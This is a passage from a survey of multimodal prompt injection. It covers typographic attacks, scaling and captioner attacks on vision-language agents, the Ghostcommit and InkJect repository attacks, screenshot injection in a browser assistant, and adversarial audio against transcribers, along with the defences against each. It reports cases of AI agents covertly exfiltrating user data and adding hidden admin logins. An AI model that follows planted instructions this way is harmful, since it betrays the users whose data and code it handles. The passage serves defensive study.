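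It is hard to say how often this would happen. The images in İncidelen and colleagues' study contained no instructions, and in experiments that did put instructions in images, the model's task was mostly to answer a question or carry out an action, not to transcribe. A model trained only to transcribe is probably harder to divert than a general assistant prompted to transcribe, if only because it has learned to do less. But that is a guess about the effect of training, and the model's structure doesn't guarantee it.

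### From an apple labelled "iPod" to written instructions

Typographic attacks mislead a model with words written inside an image, and the early ones used labels. Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described the best-known case in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with descriptions, correctly recognised a Granny Smith apple. When they stuck a paper note with "iPod" handwritten on it to the apple, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

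CLIP computes an embedding for the picture and one for each candidate description, then chooses the description whose embedding is closest to the picture's. It learned from captioned pictures on the internet, where the writing in a picture often matches the caption. A written word therefore moves the picture's embedding towards the embedding of that word. Goh and colleagues also found single units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, so the model did not process objects and written words separately.

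Anyone with a pen can label an apple, without the internal details of a neural network that Song and Shmatikov needed. The weakness extends well beyond CLIP because many vision-language models use CLIP or a close relative as their vision encoder. According to İncidelen and colleagues, Qraitem and colleagues found in 2024 that misleading words sharply reduced the accuracy of GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available vision-language model.

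For the SCAM dataset (2025), Westerhoff and colleagues collected 1,162 photographs of real objects next to handwritten notes. Many early tests had instead added the words to the pictures digitally. Misleading text reduced models' performance by up to 42%, according to a summary in *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026). Westerhoff and colleagues traced the weakness largely to the vision encoder, and found that pairing it with a larger language model helped. The note still reaches the larger model, which may be better at weighing it against the object beside it.

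A label can only change what a model takes the picture to show. Once models could discuss pictures and act on them, text in a picture could also be used to give them instructions. Greshake and colleagues took an early step in this direction in 2023 with an experiment on LLaVA, although they aimed only to make the model mislabel an image. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* covers another kind of target, programs that turn one image into another. Words printed in the original image can shift the new image towards their meaning.

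Much of the research that followed concerned jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and wants help with something harmful. FigStep, a method by Gong and colleagues, put the harmful request in a picture and succeeded in 82.5% of attempts on six open-source models. In MM-SafetyBench (2024), Liu and colleagues reported that pictures containing text could raise the attack success rate from 5% to 77%. Both figures come from models that are now several generations old, and neither measures the risk to the accounts department, where the user is honest and a third party wrote the words.

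### Legibility and attack success

Balakrishnan and colleagues at Cisco studied why some pictures of text work as attacks and others fail. They took 1,000 harmful requests from a public test collection, turned each into a picture of black text on a white background, and sent it to four models with a short message asking the model to follow the instructions in the image. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model they ran themselves. They repeated the test at 12 font sizes, and at one size they also blurred, rotated or otherwise altered the pictures.

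To compare a picture with its text, the researchers used two further models that compute embeddings for both. They scaled each embedding to length 1 and measured the distance between them:

d = ‖u − v‖

Here u is the picture's embedding and v is the text's. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The idea was that a vision-language model would respond to a picture much as it does to typed text if the two had similar embeddings.

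Across the 12 font sizes, attacks on all four models tended to succeed more often when the distance was smaller. The correlations between distance and success rate were −0.71 to −0.80 with one embedding model and −0.81 to −0.93 with the other, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decrease. The altered pictures showed the same relationship, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.89 for the first embedding model.

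These correlations are strong, but each is calculated from only 12 averages and depends heavily on the results for the smallest letters. At that size, the models could hardly read the pictures, and the attacks rarely worked on GPT-4o or Claude. Success rates rose quickly as the letters became readable, then levelled off, with Claude's even dropping a little, although the distance kept falling as the letters grew. So the distance seems to mainly measure legibility.

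The average distance did not predict which requests would succeed. The researchers sorted the requests into four families by how they were written. When presented as images to GPT-4o, requests in the family with the smallest average distance never worked, while those in a family with a larger distance worked 38% of the time. Success depended even more on the target model. At the best font size for each model, the attack success rate was 7.7% for GPT-4o, 21.6% for Claude, 48.2% for Qwen and 75.5% for Mistral.

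Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the distance could help detect attacks while a system is running. That would be difficult with an unknown picture, because the calculation needs the original text as well as the image. A defender would have to extract the text first, and could then check that text directly.

The study was also a jailbreaking test. The vendors' guardrails were switched off for the three commercial models, and the user message endorsed the instructions in the picture. Two of the four models complied more often when the same request came as typed text, so putting words in a picture does not always make a model more likely to obey them. The success rates are weak evidence of how often a model would obey a stranger's sentence in a picture that the user had merely asked about. Demonstrations on real products are more relevant to that question, although they rarely include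 a success rate.

### Screenshots in a browser

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in assistant that can open pages and act on them for the user. The user can take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that instructions in a web page could reach the assistant through these screenshots. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

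Chaikin and Sahib's page contained instructions in a colour so close to the background that a person would be unlikely to notice them. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. Chaikin and Sahib thought an OCR step might be responsible but could not confirm this because Comet's source code isn't public. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by the developer Willison, describes the demonstration, in which the user asked who the author was. The assistant looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and sent it to an outside website.

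Browsers normally stop one website from reading a user's data on another, but that doesn't prevent this attack because the assistant acts with the user's logins and can visit both sites. The attack can also work without faint lettering. Chaikin and Sahib also tested Fellou, another browser with an assistant, which somewhat resisted hidden instructions but obeyed visible ones on a page that the user had only asked it to open.

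Brave reported the screenshot flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published the details on 21 October. Its report mentions neither a reply nor a fix, and Willison said it was unclear whether either company had dealt with the problem. Brave had disclosed an earlier flaw in Comet that August, which Perplexity's head of communications said the company had fixed with Brave's help, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. On 22 October, Perplexity's security team described malicious prompt injection as an unsolved problem in a post.

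Fixing the earlier flaw evidently did not stop attacks through screenshots. If Comet does use OCR, a text filter directly after it could at least check the faint words. Better still, the browser could mark everything from the screenshot as page content, since the user asked about the picture but did not write the words in it.

### Medical images

A hidden instruction in a scan could do more harm than one in a web page, because a doctor may rely on the model's answer. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core on medical images and found all four susceptible to prompt injection. Some of the instructions were written in the images in lettering that a person would easily overlook, and they could lead a model to ignore a visible lesion.

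All four models are now old, so the study is better evidence that the problem can occur in medical use than of how often it occurs today. An attacker would also need to alter the picture before the model received it, which is harder in a hospital than on a public web page. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) has since examined the same weakness in tools meant for surgeons. Clusmann and Kather worked on both studies.

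Hospitals can't reject every scan that contains writing, because many medical images legitimately carry measurements, patient details or a marker for the left or right side of the body. Making a model ignore all writing might remove information it needs, but if it can read the left-right marker, it can also read a sentence planted beside it.

### Images in code repositories

Programmers increasingly let coding agents work on whole projects, which usually contain images as well as code. People who review proposed changes tend to concentrate on the code. In July 2026, two groups reported attacks that took advantage of this.

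The ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City published the Ghostcommit attack on 11 July, according to Hyrax's *Ghostcommit and HalluSquatting* (2026). Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains how it works. An outsider proposes a change to a software project that includes an ordinary-looking picture and a text file of conventions for AI agents. The text file refers agents to the picture, which contains the harmful instructions. A person or program that reviews only the text sees a harmless reference to an image.

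Nothing happens until a developer who has accepted the change asks a coding agent to do some routine work. The agent reads the conventions, opens the picture and follows the instructions in it, copying passwords or other secrets from the developer's files into the project's code in a disguised form. The developer's request is harmless, like the clerk's question about bills. The harmful words entered the project earlier, in a file that the text-based review didn't open.

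The result depended more on the coding tool than on the model inside it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity, but refused in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Sonnet read the instructions in the picture in all three tools, so a failure to read them does not explain the refusal in Claude Code. Every other model the researchers tried in Claude Code also refused. Each tool has its own rules for which files to load, which conventions to trust and what guardrails to apply, and the demonstration does not show which of these made the difference.

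Ghostcommit is a proof of concept, and Malwarebytes gives no success rates for it. Rankiteo's *CodeRabbit and GitHub* (2026) reports that the researchers informed the affected vendors, but it does not mention a response or a fix. Malwarebytes, which sells security software, advises companies to restrict agents' access to secrets, inspect non-text attachments, and watch for unusual attempts to read password files. Restricting access to secrets would limit the damage even if an agent followed the instructions in the image.

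The other report came from DeepKeep, a company that sells security products for AI systems. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes DeepKeep's attack, called InkJect, which the company tested on two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6). The attacker hides nearly invisible instructions in a picture in a public code repository. In one test, a developer referred the model to such a repository and asked it to add a basic information page to a website. The model also added a login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use, without telling the developer.

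All four models were susceptible to some degree, but the announcement gives no success rates, so it's unclear whether the website test was typical. DeepKeep disclosed the weakness to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Davison mentions no reply from either. DeepKeep's chief technology officer, Yossi Altevet, said the company had manipulated models that would flag and refuse the same kind of attack if it were sent as text. This is compatible with the Cisco study, in which typed requests worked better on average for some models, because many individual attacks could still work better as images.

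DeepKeep's finding that some of the altered lettering defeated OCR-based security scanners while the models still read it correctly may matter more to developers. A company that uses OCR to check images before a vision-language model reads them would therefore have a gap in its defenses, which may widen as models get better at reading difficult text and the scanner stays the same.

### Making a model less able to read

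Some image tasks don't involve reading. A model that sorts photographs of skin lesions, for example, may not need the words in them, so its developers can try to remove its ability to read. Hufe and colleagues did this with CLIP in *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025).

CLIP's vision encoder contains many attention heads, small units that move information between parts of its internal representation of a picture. Hufe and colleagues found that certain heads in the later layers passed information about written words to the encoder's summary of the whole picture. Switching off some of these heads, which required no retraining, raised accuracy by up to about 20% on pictures with misleading words and lowered it by less than 1% on ordinary pictures.

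This drawback is minor for a model that only has to name objects, but it would be unacceptable in an invoice assistant, which is useless if it can't read. Azuma and Matsui (2023) proposed a less invasive method that leaves the vision encoder unchanged and adds a learned marker before each candidate label, so that CLIP is less likely to match the label with its written form in the picture. This method suits a model that chooses from a list of labels, but an assistant that answers freely has no such list.

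Degrading the picture is a cruder way to stop a model from reading it. In tests by Balakrishnan and colleagues, heavy blur cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 0.7% for Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% for Mistral. Rotating the picture roughly halved Mistral's rate but made little difference to GPT-4o's, so a setting chosen for one model may not protect another. The researchers did not measure how these changes affected the models' ability to read ordinary text. Blur presumably works by making words illegible, so it would also obscure the supplier's name and the amount due.

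Developers of document systems can instead go back to OCR and withhold the picture from the main model. A text classifier and the main model would then receive the same string, and neither would receive words that the OCR software could not read. The classifier might still miss an attack, OCR errors would remain, and the main model would lose charts, signatures and most of the layout. An accounts department that needs only names, dates and amounts could probably accept these limits, but someone who asks a browser assistant about a screenshot often wants to know about what OCR leaves out.

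## Image resizing and captioning before the main model

Many services shrink a picture before a vision-language model receives it, because extra pixels require more computation. A phone photograph of a receipt may contain twelve million pixels, far more than the model needs to read the total. Some agents also use a captioner, which gives the main model a sentence about the picture. Resizing and captioning both discard most of the original, and an attacker who supplies the picture can influence what remains.

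### Shrinking as sampling

Software shrinks a picture by computing each new pixel from some of the old ones. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, lays a regular grid over the picture and copies the pixels at the grid points. If the new picture is a quarter as wide and a quarter as high, the software copies only one pixel in 16. Bilinear and bicubic scaling, which are also common, average the pixels around each grid point, giving the closest ones the most weight. Pixels far from any grid point may have no effect on the result.

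Shrinking an image does little harm to an ordinary photograph, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. But the reduced picture may depend on only a few of the original pixels. Changing those few can determine the whole reduced picture, while a person viewing the full-size image would see only faint specks, if they noticed anything.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, identified this uneven influence as the root cause and worked out how exposed a given method is. If the picture shrinks equally in both directions, the share r of its pixels that the software uses has an upper limit:

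r ≤ (σ / β)²

Here β is the factor by which the width and height shrink, and σ is the width, in pixels, of the area the software reads around each grid point. Nearest-neighbour scaling reads a single pixel, so with β = 4 the limit is 1/16, as in the example above. With an area four pixels wide, the limit would be 1 and every pixel could affect the result. When the share of pixels that affect the result is small, an attacker has to change only a small part of the picture, so people are less likely to notice.

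### Sheep that turn into wolves

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first attack of this kind. In its main example, people saw a sheep in the full-size picture, but the resizing software produced a wolf. The image classifier correctly labelled the resized picture a wolf, so a better classifier would not have prevented the attack. The attack worked on the default scaling methods of all three machine-learning frameworks tested.

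The researchers also tested four commercial image-recognition services, using 935 pictures of other subjects that would each turn into a sheep when resized. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent classified every one as a sheep or goat. Microsoft's Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. None of the services disclosed how it resized pictures, but this gave little protection, because software libraries offer only a few common methods and the researchers could find the right one within minutes by sending test pictures. The three Chinese companies confirmed the problem and began work on fixes, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

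Xiao and colleagues pointed out that such pictures could also get past content moderation. A moderation filter and a main model may shrink the same upload differently, so the filter can approve one picture while the model receives another. Developers can avoid this by resizing the picture once and giving the same copy to both.

### Repairs to the resizing software

Quiring and colleagues recommended area scaling, which divides the picture into blocks and averages all the pixels in each block with equal weight. When they attacked this method themselves, they could still produce the reduced picture they wanted, but only by changing the original so much that the hidden picture became visible at full size in every case. Most scaling methods in the imaging library Pillow offer similar protection because they use pixels from a wider area the more they shrink a picture. In a study with 36 participants,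 the hidden picture was always spotted in attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling.

Their other remedy works with any scaling method. Before resizing, software finds the pixels that the method will use and replaces each with the median, or middle value, of the pixels around it. An attacker would have to change about half of those surrounding pixels to control the median. The remedy stopped all the standard attacks, and the classifier gave at least 99.6% of the attack pictures their original, correct label. The remedy took roughly a tenth as long to run as the classifier. When the researchers adapted their attack to this remedy too, participants noticed the manipulation in the vast majority of cases.

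Operators who would rather reject a suspicious image than repair it can use a detector. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reported reliable detection of attacks that replace the whole downscaled image, even when the attacker adapts to the detector.

These are unusually good results for defences in this field. Quiring and colleagues attribute them to resizing being simple enough to analyse completely, unlike a neural network. But the repairs only force an attacker to make the change visible. If nobody looks at the pictures that arrive in the accounts department, a supplier can write the words openly in the image, as in a typographic attack, without exploiting resizing.

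### Assistants that read a smaller picture

Newer models accept pictures of many sizes, but the software around a model may still shrink large uploads. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed that attackers can exploit this step. The security company hid written instructions in pictures so that the words became legible only after the pictures were shrunk. The attack worked on several products that used Google's Gemini models, including Gemini's web interface and the developer tool Vertex AI Studio, as well as on Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI service Genspark.

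In the most serious demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The scaled-down picture contained instructions, and the assistant followed them, sending data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. It did this through Zapier, a service that connects applications. Zapier's default settings in this case approved every action without asking the user.

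The user could not see the instructions. Gemini CLI showed no preview, and Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture instead of the one the model received. Trail of Bits therefore recommends showing users the exact picture the model will read, though the company prefers to avoid shrinking pictures at all and to limit the size of uploads instead. Both measures would help, but a preview is useless when an agent collects pictures by itself and no user is watching. The company's strongest recommendation is to require confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action, which would have stopped the calendar theft even with the resizing flaw in place.

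Trail of Bits gives no success rates. Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, report them for an attack that adjusts an image according to the model's responses, but their evidence is weak. They tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 20 images, and their summary gives a success rate of 84.5% while their results section gives 87% to 91%. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), the Chameleon attack was much less successful than a newer attack on web agents.

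### Text that survives averaging

Quiring and colleagues think choosing a safer scaling method is enough protection, but Trail of Bits disagrees because attacks are not limited to the common methods. A study from November 2026 supports Trail of Bits, though for a different kind of image.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) worked words into pictures of busy textures, such as foliage or woven cloth. They counted an attack as successful only if a model did not report the words at 512 by 512 pixels but did report them in a reduced copy. At 64 by 64 pixels, attacks succeeded 58.75% of the time on average across four commercial models. İncidelen and colleagues found a similar effect with their softly shaded phrases, which models could read only in the small version.

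In a separate test of defences, area scaling made almost no difference: the attack succeeded 67% of the time with it and 68% without. Median filtering, compression and blurring did no better. This is consistent with the earlier results, because Quiring and colleagues stopped attackers from controlling a picture through a few influential pixels, whereas these words seem to consist of broad light and dark areas, which correct averaging preserves.

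The effect depends on shrinking the picture a great deal. The average success rate fell to 17.68% at 128 by 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. An invoice would be hard to read at 64 by 64 pixels, so a service that handles documents is unlikely to shrink them that far. Thumbnails and previews are more plausible targets. Zhao and colleagues claim only that the models did not report the words at full size, not that people would miss them.

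Agents that read the hidden instruction usually did not act on it. In a test with web agents, the one using Gemini 3 Flash reported the instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a harmful action in 4.00%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%. The baseline rates of harmful action were 2.33% and 1.67%, so in 300 cases the pictures added about five or six harmful actions per agent, too few to measure the effect precisely.

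Zhao and colleagues' defence, ScaleGuard, has a model read the full-size picture and nine reduced copies, then rejects the picture if text appears consistently in the copies but not in the original. It lowered the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the attacker had one round to adapt to the detector, ScaleGuard lowered the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of the 110 harmless pictures in these two tests. Each picture needs ten readings, and the researchers did not report how long that takes. The absolute rates depend heavily on what counts as recovering the text. With a judge that required an exact match, ScaleGuard lowered the rate from 15.7% to 5.7% in the first test.

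### Why agents use captioners

An agent that shops or searches for a user must handle pages full of pictures. It may receive a screenshot that shows each picture at a small size, along with the page's text, which leaves the pictures out. A captioner adds a short description of each picture to the text. This commonly improves the agent's performance, and a small captioner with openly published parameters can run on the user's own computer with little computation.

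Captioning also lets a seller who can upload only a photograph affect the words in the main model's input. The seller has to cause an error only in the small captioner, whose workings anyone can study, not in the large commercial model behind it. A wrong caption can contain a complete instruction or a false price even when the photograph shows no writing. OCR would find no text, and an image classifier would label the image as an ordinary motorcycle. Because the agent's own software wrote the caption, the main model may also have less reason to discount it than a description typed by the seller.

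### Captions chosen by an attacker

Researchers could control what a captioner wrote well before agents relied on captions. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) altered photographs in ways people could not notice and made a captioner describe a stop sign as a teddy bear on a bed. When they chose the target captions at random, the attack succeeded in 95.8% of cases. Some of the altered photographs also misled other captioners.

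That method needed a new calculation for each photograph. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) instead found patterns that work on almost any picture. The captioner divided each picture into 577 small squares, and each pattern changed 7 of them, or about 1.2% of the picture's area. On pictures not used to make the patterns, the captioner produced the chosen word in 94% to 96% of cases on average.

Parekh had full access to the captioner, a 2022 open model called BLIP, and did not test whether the patterns transfer to newer models. The target captions were short phrases naming an object or an insult, so the results do not show that one pattern could insert a long instruction into every caption. Parekh argues that offensive slang in captions could get past keyword filters, but the success rates measure only whether the captioner produced the words.

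Better training can make a captioner harder to control. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), attackers could choose the caption almost every time when LLaVA used its original CLIP vision encoder. Existing encoders trained to resist altered images gave partial protection against weaker attacks, but stronger attacks still largely succeeded. Only the study's own training methods suppressed the attacks while keeping caption quality high.

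### Tracing an attack through an agent

A false caption causes damage only when another component acts on it. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured how often that happens. They wrote 200 tasks in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classified-advertisements site, a shop and a discussion forum. In each task, an honest user's agent encounters a page that contains an attacker's content.

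The attacker was an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who could change only their own text or one picture. The picture filled less than 5% of the screenshot, and the changes to it were too small for a person to notice. Some attacks were meant to give the agent false information, for example about a product's colour or price, and others to redirect it, perhaps to put the seller's item in the shopping basket. Wu and colleagues chose tasks that an agent could complete without interference and started each run on the page with the attacker's content. Their results therefore show how agents respond to an attack but don't measure how often they would encounter one.

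They describe an agent as a graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow, or edge, runs from one component to another that uses its output. Each edge e has a weight that measures how much of the attacker's influence passes along it:

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

Here, c is the output passed along the edge in a given run, such as a caption. AdvIn(c) is 1 if a later component that followed c perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over runs. If 80% of captions contain the attacker's message and the main model follows half of those, the edge from the captioner to the main model has a weight of 0.8, and the edge from the main model to its actions has a weight of 0.4.

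This method measures how often an attack gets through the captioner separately from how often the main model then acts on it, whereas a single success rate combines the two. The weight of an edge depends only on the components before it, so researchers can replace the main model without measuring the captioner again.

### Results with and without a captioner

In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues attacked an open captioner that supplied text to GPT-4o. The attacker's text appeared in 92% of the captions, and 31% of the runs reached the attacker's goal. GPT-4o therefore acted on about a third of the false captions (31/92 ≈ 0.34), even though it also received the screenshot, which showed the real product. In the other two thirds, the attack may sometimes have failed because the agent could not complete the attacker's task, rather than because it was cautious.

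The researchers compared this agent with one in which GPT-4o wrote the captions itself and one with no captions.

| What the main model received with the screenshot | What the attacker changed | Captions with the attacker's message | Runs that reached the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions from an open captioner | One picture, using the captioner's parameters | 92% | 31% |
| Captions from GPT-4o itself | One picture, using CLIP models as stand-ins | 38% | 19% |
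| No captions | One picture, using CLIP models as stand-ins | None | 10% |
| The seller's written description | The description | None | 40% |

The increase in risk from 10% to 31% with the open captioner combines the effect of having a captioner with the advantage of knowing how it works, because the attacks were different. For the open captioner, the researchers could use its published parameters to calculate changes to the picture. GPT-4o's parameters are secret, so they had to make pictures that misled several CLIP models and hope that these would mislead GPT-4o as well. In practice, systems with a captioner often give attackers this advantage too, because developers tend to choose open captioners.

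The second and third rows are easier to compare because both used the same kind of attack. Adding captions from the same model nearly doubled the attack success rate. One likely reason is that a captioner processes each picture alone, while in a screenshot the picture is small and surrounded by other text. In a simplified test, the attack success rate ranged from 13%, for a small picture in a large screenshot with text describing the original, to 55%, for a picture that filled more of the screenshot and had no such text.

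Attacks through the open captioner succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 40% for instructions written directly into the product description. A site that checks sellers' descriptions for injected instructions but accepts their photographs without checking them would still face much of the risk.

### More components, more ways in

Wu and colleagues also tested agents that check their own work. In one design, an evaluator reviews the agent's actions and can make it try again. An evaluator given a correct caption reduced the attack success rate from 31% to 25%. Given the same kind of false caption as the main model, the evaluator raised the rate to 36%, because it approved more harmful actions and sometimes advised the main model to take them.

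Another design, in which the agent considers several actions and a scoring component chooses between them, gave similar results. The attack success rate was 26% when the scorer had correct captions and 38% when it had false ones. False captions given only to the evaluator or scorer still led to the attacker's goal in 8% of runs, even though the main model had correct information.

A second model's review helps if it uses different evidence. In an accounts department, a second model that reviews a payment using the same caption of a receipt as the first model may only make the payment look safer. It would need the original receipt or the supplier's details from the company's own records.

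### Defences against false captions

Wu and colleagues tried several defences on the agent with the open captioner. Telling GPT-4o to ignore instructions on the page and to trust the pictures when they disagreed with the text did not help, nor did telling it to stop as soon as it noticed a disagreement. Having a model paraphrase the untrusted text first lowered the attack success rate only from 31% to 27.5%. Paraphrasing may remove odd wording, but it preserves false information, such as a wrong price.

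A consistency check worked much better, cutting the success rate of the captioner attack to nearly zero. GPT-4o captioned each picture separately and replaced the open captioner's version if the two disagreed. But this was expensive, because each picture needed another request to the model and 70% of the pages in the experiment had more than ten pictures.

The check also relies on captions from GPT-4o, which an attacker can target instead. Wu and colleagues had already found that 38% of such captions carried the attacker's message, so they give that figure as the upper limit on the success of an attack aimed at the check. The real rate would probably be lower. An agent that uses GPT-4o's captions whenever the captions disagree closely resembles the self-captioning agent, in which 19% of runs reached the attacker's goal. That is better than 31%, but a much smaller improvement than the near-zero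 result suggests. Rules that limit what an agent may do with untrusted text would not depend on either captioner being right.

### Newer agents

The attack success rates in Wu and colleagues' study are no guide to current products, because all the models date from 2024 or earlier and companies have since replaced them several times. Even within the study, the captioner attack reached its goal in 67% of runs with GPT-4V but 31% with the newer GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. The finding that a false caption can pass from one component to the next is likely to remain true for longer than the percentages, because it concerns how the agent's components are connected.

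Zhao and colleagues observed harmful actions in about 4% of cases in 2026, but this does not show how far agents have improved, because their attack depended on shrinking the picture rather than controlling a captioner. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, which is closer to Wu and colleagues' approach, tested altered pictures on SeeAct, an agent that uses screenshots, across 13 websites. The attack was least successful on home-service sites, where listings often have small thumbnails and users choose by qualities such as a babysitter's experience. This fits the earlier finding that small pictures in large screenshots have less influence. Developers who add a captioner to such an agent could lose this protection, because the captioner would examine each thumbnail separately.

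## Speech transcription, meeting notes and video transcripts

A transcriber turns sound into text, as OCR and captioners do with pictures. Suppose the accounts department discusses a disputed bill with the supplier on a video call. An AI notetaker transcribes the call, and a language model turns the transcript into a summary and a list of tasks. A week later, the payment assistant searches those notes for what the company agreed to pay. Anyone who spoke on the call, or played a sound near someone's microphone, could have influenced the answer.

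### Transcribing first or taking the sound directly

The notetaker is a cascaded system, which transcribes speech first and then passes the text to a language model. A direct audio model has no separate transcriber. It turns sound into embeddings or tokens and processes them in one sequence with any typed text. Direct models tend to respond faster, and their developers hope they will use information that a transcript leaves out.

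A basic transcript contains the words but not the speaker's voice, tone or position in the room. If a manager says sarcastically, "Sure, let's pay them twice," the transcript reads as an approval. A remark from a television across the room can look like a request from the user. Many notetaking apps add speaker names, but these are estimates and may be wrong.

A transcript is a good place for a filter because, in a cascaded system, a text classifier can check it before the main model reads it. A model that processes audio directly has no transcript. One made separately for the filter may not match what the model takes in, which is also a weakness of adding OCR to a vision-language model.

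It is less clear that direct models make good use of the extra information. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, measured what a transcript loses for a given task as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here A is the sound, T is the transcript and Y is the correct answer. I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. ΔI is close to zero for sorting news stories by topic, because the words are enough, and it should be larger for detecting sarcasm. Billa hypothesized that when ΔI is close to zero, a direct model and a cascade built on the same language model will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

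Ultravox, one of the four direct models tested, came close to this. When it and its matching cascade both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio, another direct model, agreed with its cascade much less. On recognising emotion, where the sound ought to help, all three open direct models did worse than a strong cascade that received only text. Billa also found words from the transcript in the internal states of direct models, and showed that the models needed this text-like information to do their tasks. A direct model may therefore produce something like a transcript internally, where no text filter can examine it.

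Neither cascades nor direct models are clearly better in noise. Billa's cascades lost less accuracy than the direct models when other people were talking in the background. But *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that a single direct model beat a closely matched cascade at every noise level.

### What people hear and what the transcript contains

Speech can mislead the main model even when the transcriber makes no mistake, so it helps to separate three cases.

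| Case | What people hear | What the transcript contains | What a text filter could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken instruction | The instruction | The same words | The instruction, but not whether the speaker had the authority to give it |
| Altered sound | A noise, an echo or nothing unusual | Words that nobody spoke | The added words, but not that they are false |
| Speech aimed at the summary | An ordinary contribution | The same words | Nothing that looks like an attack |

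The table describes cascaded systems. With a direct model, altered sound can change the answer without any transcript to show the added words.

### Spoken instructions

A supplier might say on a call that all future payments should go to a new account. The transcriber gets every word right, the notetaker lists the change as a task, and the payment assistant later treats it as a company decision. A person on the call would know that the supplier had asked for the change and nobody had agreed to it.

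Current models are not good at telling which spoken commands they should act on. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (2026) tested direct audio models on 1,018 controlled examples. The models often recognised a command correctly but did not reliably judge whether to act on it, for example when it came from a bystander. Further training taught a model much of what the test required, but it did not learn a rule for ignoring nearby speakers that held reliably across settings.

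Authority is harder to judge than distance, because it depends on what people said earlier. In one part of *MSI-Bench* (2026), a speaker asks the assistant to do something that only another person may approve. If that person has already agreed, the assistant should do only what they approved. If they have refused, it should refuse, and if they are undecided, it should check with them. The notetaker on the supplier's call would also need to distinguish a request from a decision.

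### Earlier attacks on speech recognition

Attacks that make a transcriber output words people do not hear are about a decade old. In 2016, researchers demonstrated hidden voice commands, garbled sounds that phones recognised as speech but people struggled to understand. DolphinAttack, in 2017, used ultrasound, which people cannot hear but a microphone's imperfections can turn back into a usable signal. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner slightly altered recordings so that a speech-recognition system output a sentence of their choice.

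Most of the systems these attacks targeted are gone. The voice assistants of the time matched speech to a short list of commands. Many of the attacks also needed exact timing and a new calculation for each recording, so they would not have worked on a live conversation. *GhostPrefix* by Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) reports that by 2024 researchers had found a short sound that could be placed before any speech to make OpenAI's transcriber Whisper return an empty transcript more than 97% of the time.

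### Words that nobody spoke

Liu, Innuganti and Yan made transcribers add words that nobody had said. Using a copy of a transcriber, they computed a sound about a second long that the software transcribes as a chosen phrase. The sound works whatever the next person says, so an attacker does not need to know the conversation in advance. To people, it sounds like an everyday noise.

The researchers tested the attack on 13 openly available transcribers. When they joined the sound to recordings digitally, the chosen phrase appeared at the start of the transcript 97.6% of the time on average, usually with the real speech intact after it. A separate version that replaced the whole transcript succeeded 93.4% of the time on average. Playing the sound through a loudspeaker in an office, a flat and a car lowered these rates only to 91.5% and 89.5%, respectively. The attack also worked on five people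 speaking freely.

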